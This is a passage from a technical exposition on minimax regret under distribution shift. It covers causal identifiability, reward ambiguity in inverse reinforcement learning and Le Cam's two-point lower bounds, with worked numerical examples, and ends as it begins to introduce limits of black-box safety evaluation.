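For almost any causal model, a different model would produce the same observational data. The clinic example needed carefully chosen numbers only to reverse the best action between the two models.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves this for *structural causal models*. Such a model has background variables, which are determined by factors outside the model, and a probability distribution over them. It also has observed variables, each computed by a function from some of the background variables and some of the other observed ones. At the clinic, frailty and luck are background variables. One function uses them to determine the treatment, and another uses the treatment, frailty and luck to determine whether the patient recovers. Setting the treatment means replacing its function with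 a constant.

A single model of this kind answers questions at three levels.

1. Seeing: how many of those who took the tablet recovered?
2. Doing: how many would recover if everyone took it?
3. Imagining: would this patient, who had the injection and did not recover, have recovered on the tablet?

Answers at a higher level of the causal hierarchy determine those at lower levels. For example, *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that observation is an intervention that sets nothing. However, the causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost all structural causal models, complete information at one level leaves some questions at the next level up unanswered. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, like a single point on a dartboard. Bareinboim and colleagues add that no amount of data or computing time makes up for the missing information.

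*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) studies a family of models with n variables in which answering every question about interventions requires more information than even infinite observational data contain. The missing information, measured in bits, grows in proportion to n².

The theorem explains why equivalent worlds are so common, but it does not bound regret. It guarantees only that some question about interventions has different answers in the two models, which is also true of Yu's coin-toss pair, where a learner incurs no regret. The theorem also assumes that the learner has only the data. Someone who knows part of the causal structure can often work out the effect of an action from observations alone, and much of the same paper explains how.

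### Experiments from somewhere else

Sometimes a learner has experimental data, but from a different population. Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl developed a theory of *transportability* to determine when results from one population apply to another. The analyst draws a causal diagram and marks the mechanisms that may differ between the source and the target. An effect is transportable if the diagram and what is known about the two populations determine its value in the target.

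The standard way to prove that an effect is not transportable is to construct two models. Both must fit the diagram, give the same results for every experiment in the source, and give the same observations in the target. If the effect in the target differs between them, no method can calculate it from the diagram and those results.

The clinic's table provides such a proof. Suppose that a second clinic has run a perfect randomised trial in which both treatments cured 60 per cent of patients, and that the diagram allows the treatments to work differently in the two clinics. One model combines this trial with world 1, and the other combines it with world 2. Both models have the same trial results and the same records from the first clinic. But the effect of giving everyone the tablet at the first clinic is 0.70 in one model and 0.55 in the other, so it isn't transportable. For a learner, the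 trial is part of the training data X, and its results have the same distribution in both worlds, so the bound of 0.067 still holds.

A better diagram can reverse the verdict. Suppose the clinics differ only in how many of their patients are frail, and the trial recorded frailty and found the recovery rates of world 2. For a target population in which 70 per cent are frail, one then reweights:

tablet: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45,

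injection: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55.

Both effects are transportable, and the learner should give everyone the injection.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that this theory only establishes what causal knowledge is needed when there is nothing else to rely on. Deep learning systems also have other inductive biases, which might in principle lead to good decisions under a shift without any causal model. Richens and Everitt investigated whether this is possible.

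### Why robust agents need a causal model

A water tank has a dial beside it. In the records, the dial and the water level are each "high" half the time, and they agree 80 per cent of the time. The dial may be a gauge that responds to the level, or a control that changes it. Someone predicting the level from the dial doesn't need to know which it is, because guessing that the level matches the dial is right 80 per cent of the time in both cases.

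Now someone announces that they will set the dial to the opposite of whatever it would have shown. If the dial is a control, the water follows the new setting, and the old rule still works. If it is a gauge, a reading of "high" now means that the level is probably low. The best predictions in the two cases are opposite, choosing the wrong one lowers accuracy by 0.6, and minimax regret is 0.3. Even though the agent knows what the shift is, it cannot tell which prediction is best without knowing whether the dial controls the water level or measures it.

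Richens and Everitt prove a general version of this. Their agent observes some of the variables in its environment, makes one decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

- the decision does not influence the environmental variables that affect utility, as when a forecast leaves the weather alone;
- the best policy depends on the probability distribution of the environment, since otherwise one fixed policy would do everywhere.

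The shifts are *local interventions*, which change a variable's value by a rule that ignores all the other variables, such as fixing it, flipping it or adding a constant. The agent must also handle random mixtures of these. For almost all such problems, the agent's optimal policies under every mixture are enough to reconstruct the causal diagram and joint distribution of all the variables that influence utility. The exceptions are finely tuned problems, such as one where a variable changes the spread of an outcome but not its average.

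The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. In the tank example, suppose an observer fixes the dial at "high" and announces that the tank will also be empty with probability q. Let θ be P(level high | do(dial high)), which is 0.8 for a control and 0.5 for a gauge. The level is high with probability (1 − q)θ, so an optimal agent predicts "high" until this falls to 1/2 and "low" after that. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, the observer can deduce that

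θ = 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8,

and that the dial is a control. The observer has recovered a fact about causation from the agent's choices alone.

Real agents are not optimal, so a second theorem allows a regret of up to δ under each shift. The error in the reconstructed probabilities then grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the diagram may lack some weak arrows. If δ is 0.1, for example, an agent's switching at 0.375 shows only that θ lies between 0.72 and 0.88, which still rules out a gauge. Conversely, a third theorem shows that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can find policies whose regret is proportional to the model's error. Richens and Everitt also tested the reconstruction on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables.

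Together with the two-world argument, the theorem gives a lower bound on regret. Suppose the training data are consistent with two causal models, and a learner uses those data to produce one policy for each shift. If the policies had a regret of at most δ under every shift in both worlds, Richens and Everitt's procedure would have to recover both models, each to within a margin of error, from the same list of policies. This is impossible if the distance between the models exceeds the sum of the two margins. In that case, exceptional models aside, the learner's regret exceeds δ under at least one shift in at least one of the worlds. The argument doesn't identify that shift, which may not be one that anybody expects.

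### Agents that face few shifts

The theorem requires low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every environmental variable, including those that the agent never observes. Few real systems face such a wide range of shifts. If nobody ever touches the dial or the water, a predictor can be right 80 per cent of the time indefinitely without representing whether the dial is a gauge or a control. Richens and Everitt expect agents that face a narrower range of shifts to have some causal knowledge, though less, but they do not prove how much.

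In the tank example, if q never exceeds 0.2 and an optimal agent always predicts "high", an observer learns only that 0.8 × θ is at least 0.5, so θ is at least 0.625. This rules out the dial being a gauge but does not determine how strongly the dial controls the water. The agent loses nothing by not knowing the exact strength, because predicting "high" is best under all of these shifts.

The theorem also does not imply that training will produce a causal model. If the data do not identify the causal model, the agent cannot learn it, and the theorem then implies that the agent will not be robust. "Learning a causal model" here means only that the agent's policies, taken together, contain the same information as the model. The theorem does not settle whether anything inside the agent resembles a causal diagram.

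The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most robots and doctors. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, drop this assumption and prove a corresponding result for agents whose actions change their environment. They also show how to apply the result to sequences of decisions by an agent that sees only part of the state.

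Richens and Everitt assume the agent knows which shift has occurred. This strengthens their result, since an agent that copes without knowing the shift could also cope if it knew. For a learner, though, an unknown shift is a further source of equivalent worlds. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) note in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* that two different shifts can turn the same original distribution into the same new one. They give the example of a fair coin that comes up heads three quarters of the time after someone has altered it.

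Their numbers also apply to the tank. Suppose we know the dial is a gauge that used to be perfect and read "high" half the time, but now reads "high" three quarters of the time. One possible fault turns half of the "low" readings into "high" and leaves the "high" readings unchanged. A second possible fault turns every "low" into "high" and half of the "high" readings into "low". If the dial now reads "low", the water is certainly low under the first fault and certainly high under the second. A "high" reading is correct two times in three under the first fault and one time in three under the second.

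If each correct prediction is worth 1, the smallest possible sum of regrets is 1 for a "low" reading and 1/3 for a "high" one. Weighting these by how often the readings occur gives a separation of 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. Every predictor therefore has a regret of at least 1/4 under one of the faults, and tossing a coin achieves this minimum. Opening the tank once would help reduce the regret, but watching the faulty gauge for longer would not.

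## Rewards that agree in training and disagree under new dynamics

In the examples so far, the learner was mostly unsure how its environment worked. Suppose instead that it knows exactly what every action does, before and after a shift, but does not know which outcomes people want. This is the usual situation in *reward learning*, where an algorithm infers a reward function from people's behaviour or stated preferences and then computes a policy that maximises it.

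A *reward function* r assigns a number r(z, a, z′) to each step from state z to successor state z′ by action a. The *transition function* τ gives the probability of each successor given z and a, and a change of dynamics is a change in τ. A reward t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the *discount factor*. Each world in this section has its own true reward function, and a policy's welfare is the expected discounted sum of that reward at deployment.

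### Working back from behaviour to reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from someone's actions, which requires an assumption about how the actions depend on the reward. Let Q(z, a), the *Q-value*, be the expected total from taking action a in state z and acting optimally afterwards. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the three usual assumptions. An optimal demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q-value. A *Boltzmann-rational* one makes mistakes, but makes costly mistakes less often:

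P(a | z) is proportional to exp(β · Q(z, a)),

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. The third kind of demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, which leads to a similar formula.

All three kinds respond to expected totals, so they can behave the same way under different rewards. In an invented example, a skipper decides each morning whether to sail or to stay in harbour and mend nets. If he sails, the wind takes the boat to cove A or cove B with equal probability, and he fishes wherever he lands. A learner has a record of his decisions over several years. Later, a new breakwater causes every boat that sails to end up in cove B. The table shows two possible reward functions.

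| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Sailing, before | Sailing, after | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| r₂ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Before the breakwater, under either reward, an optimal skipper sails every day and a Boltzmann-rational one with β = 1 sails on 62 per cent of days. The two worlds are therefore observationally equivalent. After the breakwater, sailing is better by 0.5 under r₁, and staying is better by 0.5 under r₂. Minimax regret is therefore 0.25, which a learner achieves by sailing half the time. An algorithm that picks one reward and maximises it has a worst-case regret of 0.5. The skipper would know what to do, but his past decisions do not depend on how he values the two coves separately.

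### Two ways to change a reward without changing behaviour

Replacing r₁ with r₂ moves one unit of reward from cove B to cove A and leaves the average of the two alone. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this *S′-redistribution*, after their symbol for the successor state. Under dynamics τ, r₂ is an S′-redistribution of r₁ if, for every state z and action a,

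E[ r₂(z, a, z′) ] = E[ r₁(z, a, z′) ], with z′ from τ(z, a).

The definition also allows any change at all to the reward for a step that has probability zero.

The other change is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(z), the potential, to each state and adds a difference of potentials to each step:

r₂(z, a, z′) = r₁(z, a, z′) + γΦ(z′) − Φ(z).

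Along a path through states z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(z₁) − Φ(z₀)] + γ[γΦ(z₂) − Φ(z₁)] + … = −Φ(z₀).

Every term cancels except the first potential, so all policies that start from z₀ lose the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. The terms cancel on every path, and hence under any dynamics.

Whether a change in reward preserves behaviour depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose a traveller can go straight to a destination for a reward of 0.5, or go through a halfway point for a reward of zero. A second reward function gives 9 more for reaching the halfway point and 10 less for the step after it. If γ is 0.9, the total for the detour changes by 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and the traveller behaves as before. If γ is 0.8 at deployment, the total changes by 9 − 0.8 × 10 = 1, and the detour becomes the better route. The gap between the routes is again 0.5 under each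 reward function. A change in γ from 0.9 to 0.89 has the same effect if the amounts added and subtracted are 90 and 100.

Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. A learner that picks the wrong reward from this class still finds an optimal policy, and so incurs no regret, as long as the dynamics and discount factor don't change.

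### How far apart the rewards can be

In the boat example, sailing was worth 1 after the breakwater under one reward and 0 under the other. A lemma shows that these values could have been anything. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) state it as Lemma 114. Take any reward r₁, any training dynamics τ₁ and deployment dynamics τ₂, and any list of target values v(z, a). Then there is a reward r₂ such that

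- under τ₁, r₂ has the same expected value as r₁ for every state and action;
- under τ₂, r₂ has expected value v(z, a) for every state and action at which τ₁ and τ₂ differ.

The proof treats each state–action pair separately. Write the unknown rewards r₂(z, a, z′) as a vector x with one entry per successor state, and write the two successor distributions as vectors too. The two requirements are then linear equations:

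τ₁(z, a) · x = the training average of r₁, and τ₂(z, a) · x = v(z, a).

Two equations in several unknowns have a solution unless one left-hand side is a multiple of the other. Two distributions that are multiples of each other must be equal, because probabilities add up to 1. The two distributions here differ, so a solution exists. Pairs whose transitions have not changed keep their values from r₁.

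If the data have the same distribution under any two rewards that differ by S′-redistribution, a learner cannot use the data to distinguish r₂ from r₁. The true reward for any action whose transitions have changed could then be high enough to make that action the best or low enough to make it the worst.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an agent on a grid whose edges wrap around. In training the floor is slippery, so a step right lands directly right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. At deployment every step goes where the agent intends. One reward function that fits their description gives 1 for any step that ends further right, −1 for any that ends further left and 0 for the rest. Another gives −1 for a step directly right and 2 for a diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. In training, both average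 1 for choosing right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down. At deployment, the first gives 1 for choosing right and the second gives −1.

If γ is 0.9, going right for ever is worth 10 under the first reward and −10 under the second. Every policy's value under one reward is the negative of its value under the other, so its two regrets add up to 20. The separation is therefore 20, so every learner has a regret of at least 10 in one of the worlds, and going up for ever achieves this minimum.

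### Limits on the size of rewards

Lemma 114 puts no limit on the size of the rewards it constructs. If the skipper's rewards for the two coves can be any pair of numbers that average 1, then after the breakwater, sailing could be worth any amount, and minimax regret is infinite. This happens because the lemma allows worlds in which a day's fishing is worth a million times as much as a day of mending nets.

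Now suppose that the rewards for both coves lie between 0 and 2. Sailing after the breakwater is then worth between 0 and 2, so it can be better than staying by at most 1.5 and worse by at most 0.5. With two actions, the exact minimax regret is the product of these two differences divided by their sum, (1.5 × 0.5)/(1.5 + 0.5) = 0.375. If the rewards lie between 0.5 and 1.5 instead, staying is never better than sailing, so minimax regret is zero.

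The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let B be the width of the range allowed for rewards, and let d be the total variation distance between an action's successor distributions before and after the shift. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

1. Switching from one distribution to the other changes the average of any admitted reward by at most Bd.
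2. Two rewards with the same training average therefore have deployment averages at most 2Bd apart.
3. If the learner must choose once between this action and an alternative of known value, and neither is better in every world, the two largest advantages D₁ and D₂ add up to at most 2Bd.
4. D₁D₂/(D₁ + D₂) is never more than a quarter of D₁ + D₂, so

   R* ≤ Bd/2.

For the breakwater, B is 2 and d is 1/2, which gives a limit of 0.5. The exact value is 0.375. A smaller shift may do no damage. For example, if the breakwater only reduces the chance of reaching A from 50 to 40 per cent, sailing is worth between 0.8 and 1.2 and is still best in every admitted world.

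Skalse and Abate measure how much two rewards disagree on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if the dynamics change at even a single state–action pair, the disagreement between rewards that were indistinguishable in training can be arbitrarily close to 1. Their scale adjusts all rewards to a common size before comparing them, and their proof adds larger and larger multiples of a reward that averages zero in training. Limiting the size of rewards rules out the larger multiples, and slight shifts then cause only slight regret.

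Step 2 requires that the data determine the training average. Boltzmann-rational choices do this if β and the value of staying are known. But if an optimal skipper always sails, we can infer only that sailing averages at least 0.5. The rewards could then be 1 in A and 0 in B, and the small shift to 40 per cent would make staying better by 0.1.

### Which kinds of data leave the reward open

Q-values depend on the reward only through its average over successor states, so S′-redistribution doesn't change anything that can be computed from them. Skalse and colleagues work out what several kinds of data, even in infinite amounts, leave undetermined about the reward.

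| Data | What they leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Q-values | S′-redistribution |
| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| Policy of an optimal demonstrator who uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy comparisons of complete paths | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; rewards for steps that no path reaches |
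| Noisy comparisons of partial paths | Rewards for impossible steps |

In the environment that produced the data, all of these ambiguities are harmless, because they preserve every optimal policy. After a change in dynamics, Lemma 114 applies to the first three rows but not to the comparisons. Under the usual model, a person who compares two paths with total rewards G₁ and G₂ prefers the second with probability

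exp(βG₂) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)].

Suppose the skipper compares a trip that ended in cove A with one that ended in cove B, and β is 1. He prefers A half the time under r₁ and 88 per cent of the time under r₂, so a learner can tell the two apart with enough comparisons. The ambiguity returns if the breakwater sends boats to a third cove that nobody could reach before, or if he compares plans instead of trips, because his preference between sailing and staying depends only on the average reward.

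Error-free comparisons contain less information about rewards than noisy ones. A skipper who never makes a mistake might rank a trip to A above a day in harbour, and a day in harbour above a trip to B. Rewards of 2, 0.5 and 0 fit this ranking, but so do 0.6, 0.5 and 0. If A and B are equally likely, sailing averages 1 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, so the ranking doesn't determine whether he should sail, even without a shift. If he makes mistakes according to the formula, their frequency reveals the size of the difference between two rewards. Skalse and colleagues therefore list error-free comparisons as an exception to the rule that ambiguity is harmless in a fixed environment. They also warn that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

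Much of the field assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action, which leaves nothing to redistribute among successors. An appendix to the same paper concludes that, for such rewards, Boltzmann-rational policies leave the same things undetermined as comparisons do. The boat is a counterexample. Treat each cove as a state, with its reward attached to the act of fishing there, and take γ = 1 for simplicity. Both r₁ and r₂ now depend only on the state and action, and the skipper's decisions are still the same under both, but comparisons of trips still distinguish them. The two rewards are related by

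r₂(z, a) = r₁(z, a) + γE[ Φ(z′) ] − Φ(z), with z′ from the training dynamics,

where Φ is −1 in cove A, 1 in cove B and 0 elsewhere. In ordinary potential shaping, the added amount depends on where the boat actually lands, so it cancels under any dynamics. Here the formula uses an average over the training wind, and the cancellation fails once the breakwater changes that average.

### Data from several environments

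Suppose that on some days before the breakwater, a north wind blew and boats reached cove A three times in four. Sailing on those days was worth 1 under r₁ and 1.5 under r₂. A Boltzmann-rational skipper with β = 1 would sail on 62 per cent of them under r₁ and 73 per cent under r₂. The average rewards for the two winds give two equations in two unknowns, which together determine the reward for each cove.

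An optimal skipper would sail on all of those days under either reward, so watching him in the north wind would not show which reward is true. To learn that from him, one must watch him in a wind for which the two rewards have different optimal actions. If the boat reached A only one time in five, sailing would be worth 1 under r₁ and 0.4 under r₂, and he would stay in harbour if r₂ were true.

The number of environments needed depends on which variables can affect the reward. If the reward can depend on the successor state, each state–action pair has its own list of unknown rewards, and each environment supplies one equation for that list. The data then determine an action's average reward at deployment only if its new successor distribution is a linear combination of those in training. With three coves, the skipper's records would need to cover three sufficiently different winds to determine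 the average reward under any new wind. If the reward depends only on the state and action, a single set of potentials has to account for all the states and actions at once. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) report in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work has shown two sufficiently different environments can be enough for such rewards when the demonstrators value unpredictability.

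Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a measure of "sufficiently different". Each environment has a set of reward changes that would not affect behaviour there. These sets are flat spaces, like lines or planes, and a series of *principal angles* describes how they are tilted relative to each other. The smallest angle is always zero, and the second smallest controls how well a reward inferred from two demonstrators transfers to a new environment. A larger angle gives a better guarantee. If the angle is small, some reward change that has no effect on behaviour in one environment has almost none in the other, so small errors in the data leave a long, thin region of possible rewards.

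Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environments. Their algorithm goes through all the available dynamics in turn, then repeatedly collects a demonstration in whichever would reveal the most about uncertain parts of the reward. Their guarantee for an arbitrary new environment is an upper bound with two terms. One shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other is proportional to gB², where B bounds the size of the reward's parameters and g measures how much behaviour in the new environment depends on features of the reward that none of the training environments reveal. More demonstrations in the same environments do not reduce this term, but it disappears if the training environments together reveal everything about the reward that matters in the new one.

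They tested the method on randomly generated problems with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations spread over ten environments, they computed the worst regret across 1,000 new environments. The table gives results for training sets whose environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, and for training sets in which some environments were much more alike than others.

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
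|---|---|---|
| Actively chosen environments, no initial rotation | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| All environments in rotation | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copying the demonstrator in one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Inferring a reward and maximising it did worse than copying the demonstrator when there was only one training environment. A common reason for inferring a reward is that it should transfer better than copied behaviour, but in these tests it did so only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

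In another test, the active learner often requested demonstrations in mazes where no goal was reachable. The demonstrator then moved at random, which showed that all the ordinary squares were equally good. These experiments used small problems and demonstrators who followed the assumed model exactly. If demonstrators depart from the model, the guarantee has an additional error proportional to how suboptimal they are.

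Collecting data from more people in one environment improves coverage of the states, but it doesn't distinguish between rewards that agree in that environment. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) pools demonstrations from agents with different but related rewards, so an agent can leave some states unvisited if others visit them. But if a hundred skippers with different tastes all sailed in the same wind, their records would give us only one average per skipper, and we couldn't tell how any of them values A relative to B.

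A learner can also transfer a reward from a single environment if it makes a further assumption. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove regret guarantees for one training environment and one target. They fix the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy, which picks out one reward from those that fit the demonstrations. They compare two ways of estimating this reward and show that estimating it jointly with the target policy makes the result less sensitive to one source of error in the training data. Both methods estimate the same reward, so the choice between them does not affect the ambiguity about which reward is correct.

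In the boat example, fishing is the only action in each cove, so an analyst who fixes the average reward there must state in advance what each cove is worth. If the analyst sets both to zero, the fitted reward assigns the whole value of 1 to sailing. The learner then sails once the breakwater is in place, which is right if the skipper likes the coves equally but loses 0.5 if he cares only about A.

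## When the training data almost tell the worlds apart

A learner could not tell from the warehouse's records whether colour or weight matters, because every red parcel in them was light. Suppose instead that one training parcel in a thousand was red and heavy, and that the records include where it should have gone. The training data then have different distributions in the two worlds, so the proof that every learner has a regret of at least 0.24 in one of them no longer applies. But a learner with a hundred records will probably never see a red heavy parcel, so it is hardly better off than before.

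Lucien Le Cam's *two-point method* (1973) gives a bound for this case. It picks two worlds from S and bounds how well any learner can do in both. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of three standard techniques for minimax lower bounds. The other two, Assouad's and Fano's, compare many worlds at once.

### The overlap between two distributions

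Let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the probabilities that worlds 1 and 2 give to a complete set of training data x. The event whose probability differs most between the worlds consists of all the data sets that are likelier in world 1, so the total variation distance is

TV = Σ max( p₁(x) − p₂(x), 0 ) = 1 − Σ min( p₁(x), p₂(x) ).

The last sum is the *overlap* of the two distributions. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if no data set is possible in both worlds.

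Let d be the separation of the worlds, the smallest possible sum of a policy's regrets in them. For any learner L,

R(L, s₁) + R(L, s₂) = Σ p₁(x) · R(L(x), s₁) + Σ p₂(x) · R(L(x), s₂)

≥ Σ min( p₁(x), p₂(x) ) · [ R(L(x), s₁) + R(L(x), s₂) ]

≥ d(1 − TV).

The second line replaces each probability with the smaller of the two, which cannot increase the total because regret is never negative. The rest of the proof is the same as for identical data, and it gives

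max[ R(L, s₁), R(L, s₂) ] ≥ (d/2)(1 − TV).

For observationally equivalent worlds, TV is 0 and the bound is d/2, as before. If TV is 1, the bound is zero, as it should be, because the data then always show which world produced them.

The overlap also gives an upper bound on regret. A learner can guess the world under which its data are more likely and take the best action for that world. Its probabilities of guessing wrong in the two worlds add up to the overlap, 1 − TV, so its regret is at most the larger welfare gap times 1 − TV. If S contains only these two worlds, minimax regret shrinks to zero exactly when the overlap does.

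Unequal weights can again improve the lower bound. For the parcels, d is 0.4, so the formula gives 0.2(1 − TV). The same steps with weights of 0.4 on colour and 0.6 on weight give 0.24(1 − TV).

### One revealing parcel in a thousand

Let a be the share of training parcels that are red and heavy, here 0.001, and suppose that the records always name the correct place for them. A single such parcel then reveals the world. If there are none among n training parcels, the records are equally likely in both worlds, so the overlap is the probability of seeing none, (1 − a)ⁿ. Every learner therefore has a regret of at least

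0.24(1 − a)ⁿ

in one of the worlds. A learner can achieve exactly this. If it has seen a red heavy parcel, it copies what the records show, and otherwise it asks a person four times in five and uses the shelf the rest of the time.

With 1,000 records, the learner still has a 37 per cent chance of having seen no red heavy parcel, and minimax regret is about 0.088. With 10,000 records, minimax regret falls to about 0.00001.

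When a is small, (1 − a)ⁿ is close to exp(−an), which depends only on the product an, the expected number of informative parcels. A million records in which one parcel in 500,000 is red and heavy help the learner no more than 2,000 records in which one in a thousand is.

### Labels that are often wrong

Suppose now that the records name the correct place for a red heavy parcel only 60 per cent of the time. One such label no longer reveals the world, and calculating the overlap means comparing the probabilities of every possible data set. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is easier to work with:

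KL(P₁ ‖ P₂) = Σ p₁(x) · log[ p₁(x)/p₂(x) ],

where log is the natural logarithm. It measures how strongly data from world 1 favour world 1 over world 2, on average. It is zero if the distributions are identical, and it can change if the two worlds swap places. Its great convenience is that it adds up over independent records, so the divergence for n records is n times the divergence for one.

Bretagnolle and Huber published an inequality in 1978 that gives an upper bound on total variation distance in terms of KL divergence. *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) gives several proofs, one of which takes four steps.

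1. Σ min(p₁, p₂) is 1 − TV. The minimum and maximum of two numbers have the same sum as the numbers themselves, so Σ max(p₁, p₂) is 1 + TV.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these two sums is at least ( Σ √(p₁p₂) )².
3. The sum Σ √(p₁p₂) is the average of exp( ½ log(p₂/p₁) ) over data from world 1. The average of an exponential is never below the exponential of the average, which here is exp(−KL/2).
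4. Squaring gives (1 − TV)(1 + TV) ≥ exp(−KL).

Since 1 + TV is at most 2, the overlap 1 − TV is at least ½ exp(−KL). Putting this into the two-point bound gives

max[ R(L, s₁), R(L, s₂) ] ≥ (d/4) exp(−KL).

If the task is to say which world is true, and a wrong answer has a loss of 1, then d is 1. For n samples with a divergence of KL each, the bound becomes ¼ exp(−n · KL). The lecture notes *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* give it in this form for tests between two hypotheses.

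For the parcels, a label says "shelf" with probability 0.6 if colour matters and 0.4 if weight matters. The divergence per informative label is

0.6 · log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.6) = 0.2 · log 1.5 ≈ 0.081.

Everything else in the records has the same distribution in both worlds. Ten thousand records contain ten informative labels on average, so the divergence between the two worlds' records is 0.81, and the bound is 0.1 × exp(−0.81), or about 0.044. That is roughly 4,000 times the minimax regret with reliable labels. About 5,500 records are enough to guarantee a regret of at most 0.001 if the labels are reliable. If the labels are right 60 per cent of the time, the bound implies that any learner needs at least about 57,000 records for the same guarantee.

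The figure of 0.044 is also conservative. For this example we can calculate the overlap directly and compare it with what various inequalities guarantee at n = 10,000.

| Method | Overlap is at least | Worst-case regret is at least |
|---|---|---|
| ½ exp(−KL) | 0.222 | 0.044 |
| Full Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, 1 − √(1 − exp(−KL)) | 0.255 | 0.051 |
| Pinsker's inequality, 1 − √(KL/2) | 0.363 | 0.073 |
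| Direct calculation | 0.530 | 0.106 |

Pinsker's inequality is the best-known link between the two measures. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), it is stronger than the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality when the divergence is below 1.594 and weaker above that value. It gives no information once the divergence exceeds 2.

Canonne shows why this matters with the example of telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. If the probability of error may be at most 10 per cent for either coin, Pinsker's inequality shows that the task requires at least 63 tosses, and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives 51. If the limit is 0.1 per cent, Pinsker's bound is 98 tosses and the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is 271. Pinsker's bound never exceeds 98, however small the permitted error.

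KL bounds are poor estimates of how fast regret falls. In the parcel example, each informative label reduces the true overlap by about 2 per cent in the long run, but reduces exp(−KL) by 8 per cent. At 100,000 records, the KL bound is 0.00003, while the direct calculation still gives 0.009.

The KL bound is uninformative when the labels are always right. A red heavy parcel on the shelf is then impossible if weight matters, so the divergence is infinite and the bound is zero even for a single record, although the overlap for that record is 0.999. In such cases one has to calculate the overlap directly, as with (1 − a)ⁿ.

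### Floors and falling bounds

With independent records and two fixed worlds, if a single record has the same distribution in both worlds, so does any number of records, and the bound stays at d/2 regardless of sample size. If a single record's distributions differ at all, the overlap falls exponentially as the number of records grows, and minimax regret falls to zero with it.

Let ρ be Σ √(p₁p₂) for one record. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and less than 1 otherwise. For n independent records, the corresponding sum is ρⁿ. The smaller of two probabilities is at most the square root of their product, so the overlap is at most ρⁿ. With 60 per cent labels, ρ is about 0.99998, but after a million records the overlap is below 0.00000001.

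A floor can also appear when no two worlds in S are exactly equivalent. Suppose the warehouse knows that some training parcels are red and heavy but does not know their share, a. For any number of records n, S then contains worlds in which a is so small that (1 − a)ⁿ is almost 1, so minimax regret is 0.24 for every n. In each world, a learner that copies the first red heavy parcel it sees will eventually have almost no regret, but nobody can say in advance how many records it will need. Assuming a minimum value for a removes this floor. If a is at least 0.001, for example, minimax regret is at most 0.24 × 0.999ⁿ.

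Lower bounds for ordinary statistical problems, with no distribution shift, also use different worlds for different sample sizes. Suppose an old treatment cures half of all patients, and a new one cures either ½ + g or ½ − g. Both welfare gaps are g, and so is the separation. For small g, a trial on one patient has a divergence of about 8g², so the bound for n patients is

(g/4) · exp(−8ng²).

If g is large, the trial quickly shows which treatment is better. If g is tiny, the choice hardly matters. The bound is largest at g = 1/(4√n), where it is about 0.038/√n, or about 0.0004 for 10,000 patients. This regret doesn't depend on a shift, and a larger trial always helps reduce it. It therefore comes from *uncertainty* in the earlier sense, unlike a floor from equivalent worlds, which comes from *ambiguity*.

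A learner may face both at once. Upper bounds can have the same two parts. In *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the guarantee for a reward model fitted directly to scores includes terms that shrink with more data and a misspecification term that does not.

### Testing a model before release

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) applies the two-point method to an evaluator who can run an AI model but not look inside it. The evaluator runs the model on m inputs drawn at random from an evaluation distribution and uses the outputs to estimate its *deployment risk*, the average loss in use, where losses lie between 0 and 1.

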